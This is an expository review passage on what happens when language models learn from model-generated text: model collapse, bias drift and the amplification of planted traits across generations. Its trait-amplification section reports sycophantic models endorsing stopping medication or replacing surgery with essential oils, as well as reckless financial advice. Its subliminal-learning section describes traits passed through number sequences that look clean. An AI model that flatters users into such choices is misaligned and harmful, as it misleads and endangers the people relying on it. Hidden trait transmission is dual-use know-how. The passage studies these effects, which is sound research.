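Chains of human learners produce useful languages when the learners have to communicate, so researchers have tried similar experiments with models. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), models learned random words for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number, then used them with a partner. In the most structured language, every word for two objects ended in "pepi" and every word for three ended in "pitite". The words did not always distinguish colour, however, since "ginupepi" meant both two blue and two orange objects of the same shape. The study also passed words on to later generations of learners.

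*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of models and 15 mixed pairs on a task in which one partner named a picture and the other had to pick it out from three others. The model was Llama 3 70B. Pairs of people succeeded 52% of the time in the first round and 80% in the fourth. Mixed pairs also managed to communicate but did less well, succeeding 66% of the time.

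After playing, people had a separate word for 84% of the pictures, while pairs of models had one for only 62%. The need to communicate usually prevents ambiguity among people, but it didn't among these models. Languages from mixed pairs had shorter and more varied words than those from models alone, and resembled human languages more, so a human partner seems able to counteract a model's tendency to reuse words. The researchers had the model always choose its most probable word, which may account for some of the lack of variety. The experiment also followed pairs over only four rounds, so it doesn't show what would happen if new learners kept joining.

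Results can also depend on how capable a model is. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky started chains with random names for colours. Over the generations, the naming systems became more efficient, conveying colours more accurately for their complexity. Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of efficient systems found in human languages, while the other models tested settled on simple ones. A strong bias towards simplicity may therefore be a limitation of weaker models rather than a property of all language models.

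### Why training could lead somewhere else

In a prompt chain, the same model processes the text at every step. If each step moves the text halfway towards the model's usual tone, the text ends up at that tone and stays there. Training the model on those texts would change its usual tone, so the next generation of texts would settle on a different one. Training could also change how the model answers unrelated questions, which a prompt chain cannot do.

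Models also learn from examples differently in training than in a prompt. Training to predict text penalizes a model for departing from the proportions in its data, and enough training examples can overcome a tendency that 20 examples in a prompt would leave intact. In a prompt, the model follows an instruction such as "continue this story" and is not penalized for ignoring the proportions. A bias that grows in a prompt chain might therefore shrink in training, or the reverse.

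Ren and colleagues expect the same trends because training also makes a model more likely to produce what its predecessor wrote. They found that answers grew longer over repeated rounds of preference optimization. In that experiment, however, another model ranked the answers, and telling it to prefer concise ones limited the growth, so the result depended on the ranking model as well as on the tendencies of the model being trained. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) tests learning through weight updates separately, by fine-tuning models on 50,000 passages per generation.

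## Retraining loops and the loss of variety in text

Unlike a prompt chain, which leaves the weights unchanged, a retraining loop uses each generation's output as training data for the next, so a model may never learn what its predecessor left out. Researchers call the resulting loss of rare content and variety "model collapse". They disagree about how likely it is, partly because they define it differently.

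### How rare content disappears

Suppose a model learns the exact proportions of everything in its training data, then writes M passages at a temperature of 1, and the next model learns only from those.

1. A kind of passage with probability q appears qM times on average. By chance it may not appear at all, with a probability of (1 − q)^M, or roughly e^(−qM).
2. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back.
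3. If it does appear, its frequency drifts up or down by chance, and these errors accumulate over the generations.

Such drift affects rare content far more than common content:

| Average number of appearances at the start | Gone after one generation | Gone after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% |
| 20 | Almost never | 3% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never |

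In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) regard this sampling error as the main cause of collapse. They add two causes that would remain even with unlimited data: a model may be too simple to represent its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or the training procedure may lead it to a slightly wrong answer. They also distinguish early collapse, in which rare content disappears, from late collapse, in which the output barely resembles the original data and often has little variety.

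### The 2024 experiment

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They ran the loop five times.

They measured performance by perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text then raised it again. The article describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is ambiguous. Using a graph from an earlier version of the article, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Position* that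 the later models' perplexity was 12.5% to 50% higher than the first model's, and note that the rise levelled off. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

The generated text looks worse than these figures suggest. Given a passage about medieval church builders, the first model continued with churches and dates, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced.

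This experiment doesn't isolate drift, because the models wrote with beam search. At each step, the software kept the five most probable continuations so far. This is a form of sharpening, because it searches for the likeliest text instead of sampling in proportion to probability. It tends to produce repetition, and when Shumailov and colleagues penalized repetition, perplexity doubled. However, every generation wrote in response to real passages, which should have limited the damage.

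### Adding data instead of replacing it

Older text remains available after a model is trained, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training each new generation. One replaced the old data with synthetic data, and the other added synthetic data to it. They trained small language models from random weights on short children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the old ones, the models' error on held-out stories rose with every generation. When the researchers kept all the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. The same contrast appeared at sampling temperatures of 0.3 and 1, though under replacement the error rose faster at 0.3.

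They also proved a version of this result for a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation's data contains new random noise. Under replacement, a model inherits its predecessor's error and adds an equal amount of its own, so after n generations the expected squared error is n times the first model's. If data accumulates, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the total, which divides the effect of its noise by i and its contribution to the squared error by i². The total is then

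1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A third approach uses only synthetic data but generates more of it each time. The error then grows without limit, but slowly.

| Generation | Replacing the data | Synthetic data only, growing each time | Adding to the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The language experiment is less conclusive than the proof. A model trained on accumulated data also trains for more steps, which may hide some harm. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error still rose when they replaced the original stories with a growing set of synthetic ones, so a larger dataset alone isn't enough to prevent the rise. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rare content in human writing.

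Their image experiment suggests that such content can still disappear. They trained models to generate faces, and with accumulated data the error rose slowly instead of levelling off. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some are based on a model's average error and require any increase, a catastrophic increase or growth without limit. Others are based on the loss of rare content, the loss of all variety or the appearance of invented content.

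In one experiment's graph, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the levelling off showed how to avoid collapse.

A single proof can involve several definitions of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues analysed a loop that repeatedly estimates the mean and spread of some numbers and draws new numbers from a bell curve with those values. They proved that the spread shrinks to zero and that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts away from its original value, not because the spread shrinks.

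In almost every such loop, the variance shrinks towards zero. The average variance over many loops never changes, because each estimate of it is right on average, and a few loops with a very large variance keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single run, since developers of language models train one series of models and can't average over many.

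Schaeffer and colleagues predict that error won't grow catastrophically in practice, because developers keep old data, add more and filter it better. They do expect some rare content to disappear, but don't know how much or how fast. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper that argued for accumulation, so this review isn't neutral, but its forecast fits the face experiment. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in school mathematics. Accumulated synthetic data strengthened skills a model already had and weakened those it had barely learned, a change that may not show up in an average score.

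They also calculate that a loop which copies proportions exactly would lose all variety after a number of generations proportional to the amount of data times its entropy. With the amount of text now available, developers could train trillions of models before that happened. This is reassuring about drift but not about sharpening, which more data does not slow.

### Fresh real data

Researchers have since turned to how much new human text a loop needs. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a loop that keeps all its data and adds an unlabelled mixture of real and synthetic examples each round. They proved that the estimates eventually reach the truth if a fixed share of the new data, however small, is real. If the batches are the same size, the real share can shrink towards zero, provided that the sum of (real share in round t)/t grows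 without limit. A share that falls like 1/log t meets this condition, but one that falls like 1/√t does not.

The estimate of the mean can improve very slowly when most of the new data is synthetic. If less than half is synthetic, the estimate improves about as fast as it would with real data alone, so doubling the data roughly halves the squared error. If 90% is synthetic, the setup implies that halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data.

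New web text may still be on the favourable side of that threshold. Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* reports that one in ten of 10,000 random webpages collected in July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% did, though Pew warns that pages with a detectable date aren't a random sample. Developers also create synthetic data on purpose, so the AI-written share of their training data could be quite different.

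Turgeman and Tirer define collapse strictly: a loop collapses if its estimates never reach the truth. If a loop starts with 1,000 real examples and adds only synthetic ones, their bound implies that the average variance falls by at most 0.2%, yet this still counts as collapse. Other definitions compare a model with one trained on real data alone. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model's error is much higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a loop whose error stays bounded can still collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on real data alone.

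These proofs assume that each model samples faithfully from what it has learned, and sharpening changes the result. Suppose models learn a 60/40 pattern perfectly but write at a temperature of 0.8, and equal batches of their text accumulate alongside the original. The tenth model uses the common variant 69% of the time, and the share keeps rising towards 100%, more and more slowly. If each model's text replaced the last, the tenth model would use the common variant 98% of the time. Keeping old data therefore only slows sharpening, while a steady supply of new human text limits it, as in the earlier example of models that learned partly from the original text.

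### Collapse as language change

Error measures don't show which parts of a language disappear first. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tried to predict this from research on human transmission chains. The researchers ran ten generations with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two models from 2023, with each generation writing 50,000 passages to train the next. Every generation started from the same original model (a restarted loop) rather than from the previous generation's weights (a continued loop), so only the text could carry changes forward.

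The main measure was a structure score, which is high when sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammar. For example, two sentences about different people giving different presents add to the score if both name the giver, the gift and the receiver in the same order. Human writing averaged 0.43.

The researchers considered this score their critical test because they expected ordinary collapse to make it fall steadily, while their theory predicted that it would rise and then fall. Learners would first make the text more orderly, because orderly text is easier to learn. Since nobody had to understand the text, they would then keep simplifying it until useful distinctions disappeared, which the need to communicate prevents in people.

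To imitate that need, they had a larger model, Llama-2-13B, grade each passage on whether a reader could answer questions about it, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary kept its meaning. Only the best 70% went to the next generation. In another version they kept a random 70%, to check that discarding text wasn't enough by itself. The scores for Llama 2 were:

| Condition | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
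|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| No filter, very regular starting text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Mistral gave similar results. In a separate test of understanding new combinations of familiar words and structures, Llama 2's accuracy without a filter rose from 34% to 39% and then fell to 21%.

The late fall is convincing even though each condition had only five runs and the researchers acknowledge that their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value only about 81% to 83% of the time. All five unfiltered runs ended between 0.29 and 0.33, far below where they started.

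The early rise is weaker evidence for the theory. The models may have just been cleaning up messy text, so the researchers also started from artificial text with no irregular forms. There the score rose by only 0.02, half the standard deviation among their three collections of human writing. Processes other than cultural evolution can also produce a rise and fall. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe earlier mathematical work on models trained repeatedly on their own noise-free predictions, in which the first rounds helped by reducing overfitting and later rounds hurt because the models became too simple.

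The paper's comparisons with human studies need caution. It says Hudson Kam and Newport's 2005 study showed regularization in adults, but the adults in that study mostly reproduced the variation they heard. Hudson Kam and Newport's 2009 study did find regularization in adults, when many rare forms competed. The paper also reports a close match with a human pattern that Morgan and Levy described, but they found that common phrases have the most fixed word order, whereas in this loop the rarest constructions lost the most variety.

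The paper's evidence on vocabulary is also confusing. The number of different words fell by half, from about 28,400 to 14,200, which is a clear loss. The researchers also treat a fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, as a sign of narrowing. The exponent measures how steeply word frequency drops from the most common word to the rarest, so a lower value means the remaining words are used more evenly. If both vocabularies followed the reported curves exactly, entropy would have risen from about 9.4 to 11.7 bits per word.

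### Bias, drift or sampling settings

Drift explains very little of what happened in this loop. With 50,000 passages per generation, drift alone would remove about 0.02% of the variation in ten generations, and a construction that appeared in only 100 passages would almost certainly survive. Yet the rarest quarter of the 50 constructions the researchers tracked lost 68% of their entropy, compared with 12% for the most common quarter, and rhetorical questions were among the first to disappear.

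The sampling settings are a more likely cause. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.8 and used nucleus sampling, which picks each token from only the most likely ones, up to a combined probability of 95%. If a construction starts with a token outside that group, the model can't produce it at that point, no matter how many passages it writes. A low temperature consistently makes common variants more frequent. The researchers describe this as a tighter bottleneck, but a bottleneck limits the amount of data and removes variants at random.

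They also tested other temperatures. The table gives Llama 2's results after ten unfiltered generations. The share of regular verb forms started at 0.62.

| Temperature | Structure score | Share of regular verb forms | Structure score peaked in generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 4 |

Temperature affects the speed and size of the changes, but it can't be the only cause, since most of the increase in regular verbs remained at a temperature of 1. Nucleus sampling, which was part of the default setup, may have contributed to that remaining increase. A run that sampled from all tokens at a temperature of 1 would show how much of the change comes from the models themselves.

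The verbs are the best evidence that the models have a bias of their own. By the third generation, the models were replacing rare irregular forms such as "wrung" with forms such as "wringed", and by the tenth they sometimes produced "goed". Sharpening should have had the opposite effect, because "wrung" and "went" are far more common in ordinary text. A preference for the general rule would explain the change, and the rare verbs changed first, as they tend to in human languages. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers chose irregular verbs that already varied in real usage. For some of them, the regular form may have been more common, and sharpening alone would then explain the change.

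### Filtering as a remedy

Selecting the best passages helped preserve variety as well as the structure score. After ten generations, the variety of constructions was 4.28 bits, compared with 3.14 without a filter and 3.21 with the random filter. Irregular verb forms fell by 15% instead of 43%, so the filter slowed regularization but didn't stop it.

The filter may not have worked by imitating communication. The grading model never trained on the loop's output, so it applied the same outside standard in every generation. Any filter that favoured text resembling human writing might have had a similar effect. The researchers checked whether the graders preferred text like their own and found only weak correlations, 0.23 for Llama-2-13B and 0.11 for a grader from another model family. The second grader preserved structure almost as well. These results make it less likely that the filter worked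 through such a preference, but they don't show whether it selected for usefulness to a reader or for general quality.

Theory also supports selection, if the selector has good information. In a simple mathematical model, *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) shows that discarding nearly all of the synthetic examples can remove the part of the error responsible for collapse. This requires the source of the training labels to be accurate enough in the respect used to choose examples. But *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work in which biased selection sped up collapse.

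A filter can raise the average quality of training text and still remove the text most at risk of being lost. *Position* (2026), a paper about communities with little text online, warns that automatic filters may be biased against uncommon uses of language. A filter that mistakes a dialect for bad writing would remove it from the training data faster than drift would.

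## Retraining loops that track values and dispositions

Researchers can't tell from measures of variety whether training on model output strengthens a trait, so they have to measure the trait itself in every generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) made the broadest attempt so far in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, which was roughly true when models imitated their predecessors. But traits grew when the researchers used preference optimization and never went back to the original model.

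### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues planted one trait at a time in a model and tracked that trait through a series of successors. The seven traits were sycophancy, misalignment (in the form of reckless financial advice), misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism (which they call "lucky"), a mystical and effusive manner ("bliss"), and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They planted each trait by fine-tuning an ordinary model on a small set of examples that another model had written. In one sycophantic example, a user has replaced all their books with rocks, and the model calls it a genius move.

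The seeded model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and other everyday dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next model. In most of the imitation experiments, the next model was a fresh copy of the original, so a trait could be passed on only through those answers. After each cycle, GPT-4o-mini scored the new model's answers to 12 test questions for trait strength and coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100.

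A run counted as amplification if the trait scored, in any cycle from cycle 4 on, at least 15 points above its level in the seeded model. Because a single high score was enough, noise could produce some false positives, but a trait that started above 85 could never qualify.

### Imitation mostly copies a trait or loses it

In the chat experiments, Qwen3-4B became steadily "luckier" when it had 24 seed examples and each cycle passed on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the trait fell almost to zero by cycle 6. Two more examples of a trait shouldn't weaken it, so the difference looks like chance.

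Repeat runs support this. Roe and colleagues reran settings that had produced amplification, using new random seeds. When they kept the same seeded model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait (36 for hopelessness, five for sycophancy and two for bliss). None of the 20 "lucky" repeats did. When they also planted the trait afresh, only one of 170 repeats amplified it.

That last figure may make amplification look more fragile than it is, because many of the replanted models had hardly any trait to amplify. Traits appear abruptly as seed examples are added. For hopelessness, 14 examples pushed the score just past 5, 16 pushed it past 40, and 18 pushed it past 80. A different random seed could therefore leave a model with very little of the trait.

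The same steepness may explain why small runs tended to end near the top or bottom of the scale. If a fresh model picks up a trait almost completely or hardly at all from a few dozen examples, chance differences among those examples decide the outcome. Chance has less effect in larger samples. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

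Roe and colleagues also had models write free-form documents from neutral openings, to imitate how model-written web pages enter training data. They tested three traits in four models, which had from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the 32-billion-weight model, bliss and misalignment grew when each cycle passed on 30 documents, but held steady or faded when it passed on 50. Some of the 12 cases recurred when the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate, so not all were flukes.

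### Why continued preference optimization is different

The preference experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO) on Qwen3-4B. In every cycle after the first, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the newest version better. In the main experiments, each cycle used 40 to 160 pairs of answers. The table compares the kinds of loop.

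| Training method | Each cycle starts from | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | The original model | Mostly held or faded |
| Imitating documents | The original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Imitating documents | The previous model | No significant growth |
| DPO | The original model | Mostly held or faded |
| DPO | The previous model | Bliss and "lucky" grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, misalignment barely |

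In these experiments, DPO penalized the model for moving away from its state at the start of each cycle. In a continued loop, the penalty therefore resets to zero every cycle, no matter how far earlier cycles have moved the model, and training pushes the model further in the same direction.

Suppose each retraining cycle doubles the odds that a model flatters the user. A model that starts out flattering in 10% of its answers would reach 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78% over five cycles if each cycle continued from the previous model. The rate would be 18% after every cycle if each one started again from the original model.

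Imitation has no comparable push, because training a model on a fair sample of its own text shouldn't move it in any consistent direction. This fits the result for continued document training. In the chat version, hopelessness showed the same all-or-nothing pattern whether cycles restarted or continued. Keeping the old weights therefore isn't enough to make a trait grow reliably, and the training also has to favour the trait over some alternative.

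Restarting may protect a model less than these results suggest. If DPO ran to completion on unlimited data from this loop, the standard theory would give

new odds = starting model's odds × (previous model's odds / original model's odds)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model flatters in 10% of answers, the previous model in 15%, and β is 0.1, which is within the range that Roe and colleagues tested. The ratio in brackets is about 1.59, and raising it to the tenth power gives roughly 100. Even a model restarted at 10% would end up flattering in about 92% of its answers.

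The real restarted loops didn't do this, probably because each cycle was a single pass over a small dataset. When Roe and colleagues used a larger dataset and a constant learning rate, the trait rose, but only through the second cycle. Restarting seems to work by limiting how much the model can change in one cycle, and the model could change more if a developer had much more preference data.

In the early cycles of the continued loops, trait scores were also very close to the original model's, although the trait later reached an extreme level in some runs. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the original. In that setup, the preferred and rejected answers came from models that differed little, and their scores might not have differed measurably at first.

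### What a stronger trait costs

When imitation amplified a trait, the writing usually became incoherent. The "lucky" model eventually produced almost nothing but luck-related emojis, which the judge scored near the maximum for the trait. Hopeless models repeated apologies or echoed the question. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, since a developer is unlikely to release such a model.

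Sycophancy was an exception. The amplified models' praise became repetitive, but their answers remained fluent even when they endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A developer who checked only whether the text made sense could miss the harmful advice.

Continued DPO also did less damage. Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, although sentences were very short by the fourth cycle. The more aggressive settings, however, caused coherence to collapse.

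To check whether the models were just repeating a few phrases, Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. They calculated it by exponentiating the average entropy per token. In the "lucky" runs, it rose along with the trait. It later fell sharply in the three runs where coherence collapsed. A trait can therefore spread through a model's answers while the answers become less predictable, whereas regularization, as measured by entropy, would make them more predictable.

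### Political bias over ten generations of GPT-2

An earlier experiment found steadier growth. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then gave the model the title and successive 64-token blocks of each real article. The model predicted the 64 tokens that followed each block, and the researchers joined the predictions into a new article. They trained the next generation on the new articles and continued this way for ten generations. A separate classifier labelled each article's political leaning.

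Before fine-tuning on these articles, GPT-2 produced 47.9% centrist and 46.8% right-leaning text, so little of its text leaned left. Fine-tuning on the balanced collection raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. Training on generated articles then raised it to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth generation, after which it levelled off. Most of this increase came from a decline in left-leaning articles.

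When Wang and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the real articles into each round of retraining, the right-leaning share was 41.9% in the tenth generation, lower than where it had started. Keeping all earlier data gave a similar 42.7%. In another experiment, they started with only centrist articles, and the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even with 10% real articles. Because the real articles were all centrist, the model was moving closer to its human data, though Wang and colleagues present the rise as bias amplification that real data failed to stop.

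The results for later generations are also hard to interpret because the text had become largely incoherent by the tenth generation. The classifier was accurate on real news, with an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1, but it is unclear what a political label means for an article that repeats one sentence seven times.

Wang and colleagues argue that bias and deteriorating quality have separate causes. They examined 9,216 neurons and found that weight changes were correlated with changes in bias for 3,243 of them and with changes in quality for 1,033, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap gives no sign of a common cause. These correlations can't show that the neurons caused either change. The published version of the paper, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), adds simulations in which a bias grows without any sampling error.

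### Why the two experiments differ

The studies disagree partly because they define amplification differently. The right-leaning share rose by 13.9 points from the first fine-tuned model to the peak, which is below the 15-point threshold that Roe and colleagues used. The scales aren't equivalent, since one measures the share of articles with a leaning and the other measures the strength of a trait, but a modest rise could count as amplification in one study and maintenance in the other.

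Whether the original model already had the trait probably matters more. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the original model mostly lacked, so each restart moved the loop back towards a model without them. GPT-2, by contrast, already leaned away from the left, so its own tendencies and its predecessor's text pushed in the same direction.

A third experiment supports this explanation. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on short professional biographies and measured the gap between how well it recognized men's and women's occupations. They report that this gap grew in both restarted and continued loops. The table gives results from the continued loops for two ways of generating biographies. In one, the model completed the opening of a human-written biography. In the other, it wrote a new biography after seeing three human-written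 examples. The general test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25.

| Round | Gap, completing openings | General test | Gap, writing from examples | General test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

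The gap widened in the first round, when general ability had hardly changed, which gives some support to Proskurina and colleagues' claim that bias grows before other damage is obvious. But most of the later growth coincided with a steep loss of ability. When the model wrote from examples, the gap eventually shrank almost to its starting value, but by then the model did no better than guessing on the general test. Training on the human biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, before the model saw any synthetic text.

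Wang and colleagues also had GPT-2 generate text deterministically, a strong form of sharpening that could have magnified even a slight lean to the right. An earlier study had shown that this choice can have a large effect.

### How much human data keeps a bias in check

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) asked when a bias would stay bounded in a dataset that grows as people and models add to it. In each round, people label some new examples, the current model labels others, and developers train a new model on all the data so far.

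Their condition, called consistent calibration, is that the bias in each model's output must stay within a small amount δ of the bias in its training data. This must be true for whatever mixture of labels the loop produces, and δ must not grow with the dataset. When this condition holds and people label a share h of the new examples, the bias never moves more than δ/h from its original level.

The reason is easiest to see once the new examples outnumber the old ones.

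1. Let D be the distance between the bias in the dataset and the original human level. The model adds at most δ, so the labels it produces are off by at most D + δ.
2. People's labels are not off at all. A new batch is therefore off by at most (1 − h)(D + δ) on average.
3. The dataset stops changing when new batches are as biased as the data already in it, so D = (1 − h)(D + δ). Solving this gives D = (1 − h)δ/h.
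4. The model's output is off by at most D + δ, which is δ/h.

If people label half the new data, the bias can grow to twice the error of a single round. If they label a fifth, it can grow to five times that error, and if they label none, it can grow without limit.

Sampling labels from a well-trained model keeps δ small, but always choosing the most likely label may not, as with the unclear pictures of cooks. In Taori and Hashimoto's example, doctors and nurses look alike, and two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always chooses the most likely label outputs "nurse" every time, so δ is 33 percentage points after one round.

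Their experiments showed both outcomes. An image classifier trained on a collection in which half the pictures were dogs predicted dogs only 0.8 percentage points more often after many rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels. But in a system that labelled people's activities and gender, the first model already predicted women in 90% of cases where the data had 70%. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when people supplied a fifth of the new labels, and to 95% when they supplied half. For activities that were mostly male in the data, the predictions became more male.

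They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences, restarting from the same weights in each round. After 13 rounds with nucleus sampling, which excludes only the least likely tokens, the average number of quotation marks in a completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most likely text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Which traits grow depends on what the most likely text contains, and the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5% with beam search. It stayed the same with nucleus sampling.

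### When someone chooses what to keep

People select much of the model output that reaches the web. Image generators, for instance, often offer four pictures and let the user pick one. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed a loop in which each model trains only on the outputs that users picked from the previous model. They assume that a user picks an output with probability proportional to e^r, where r is how much the user likes it.

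With many options to choose from, one generation multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward, and t generations multiply it by a factor proportional to e^(tr). The resulting distribution has the same form as the ideal result of preference optimization with a penalty that weakens as t grows. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward keeps rising until the loop produces only the outputs that users like best among those the first model could produce.

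Even a weak user preference can make a trait common over generations of retraining. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering, users choose between two answers, and each new generation is trained on the chosen ones. When only one answer is flattering, users pick it 60% of the time. If p is the share of flattering answers, the next generation's share is p + 0.2p(1 − p). The share rises to only 11.8% after one generation, but to 43% after ten and 85% after 20. If half of every training set consists of the original data, the share settles at about 12%.

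In this analysis, selection can amplify a preference even if each model starts from scratch rather than from the previous model's weights, because the selected data carry the preference forward. This holds as long as someone keeps selecting and each model learns its data accurately. Roe and colleagues' imitation loops passed on unselected answers, so their results don't test this kind of amplification.

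Mixing in original data limits the drift, but Ferbach and colleagues guarantee stability only when there is enough of it. Original data must make up more than half of each training set when each choice has two options, and more than three quarters when it has four. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop with less original data may also remain stable.

The experiments used small images from ten categories, not text. When a classifier selected the pictures that looked most like aeroplanes, the loop produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. When it selected pictures it could classify confidently, whatever the category, the categories still became unequal because it was more confident about some than others. Selecting for one quality may therefore amplify another that accompanies it. Mixing in real pictures kept the categories roughly equal, and the confidence score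 still improved.

Users' tastes can also change as they get used to a model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to this case and finds that these changes alter where the loop can settle. The selector then no longer provides a fixed target, but reference data can still stabilize the loop.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering out text that shows a trait may not always stop the trait from passing to the next model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output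 that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. The change that gave the teacher its preference also slightly altered which numbers it tended to produce. If the student starts from the same weights, the adjustments that make it produce those numbers also make it more like the teacher in other ways. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later work by Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

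The effect is real but often fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of changing all of a model's weights. The effect was strongest when the add-on was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a Qwen student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

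Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. They also tested whether the teacher and student need the same starting point. The table shows how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did, and the typical increase among those students.

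| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

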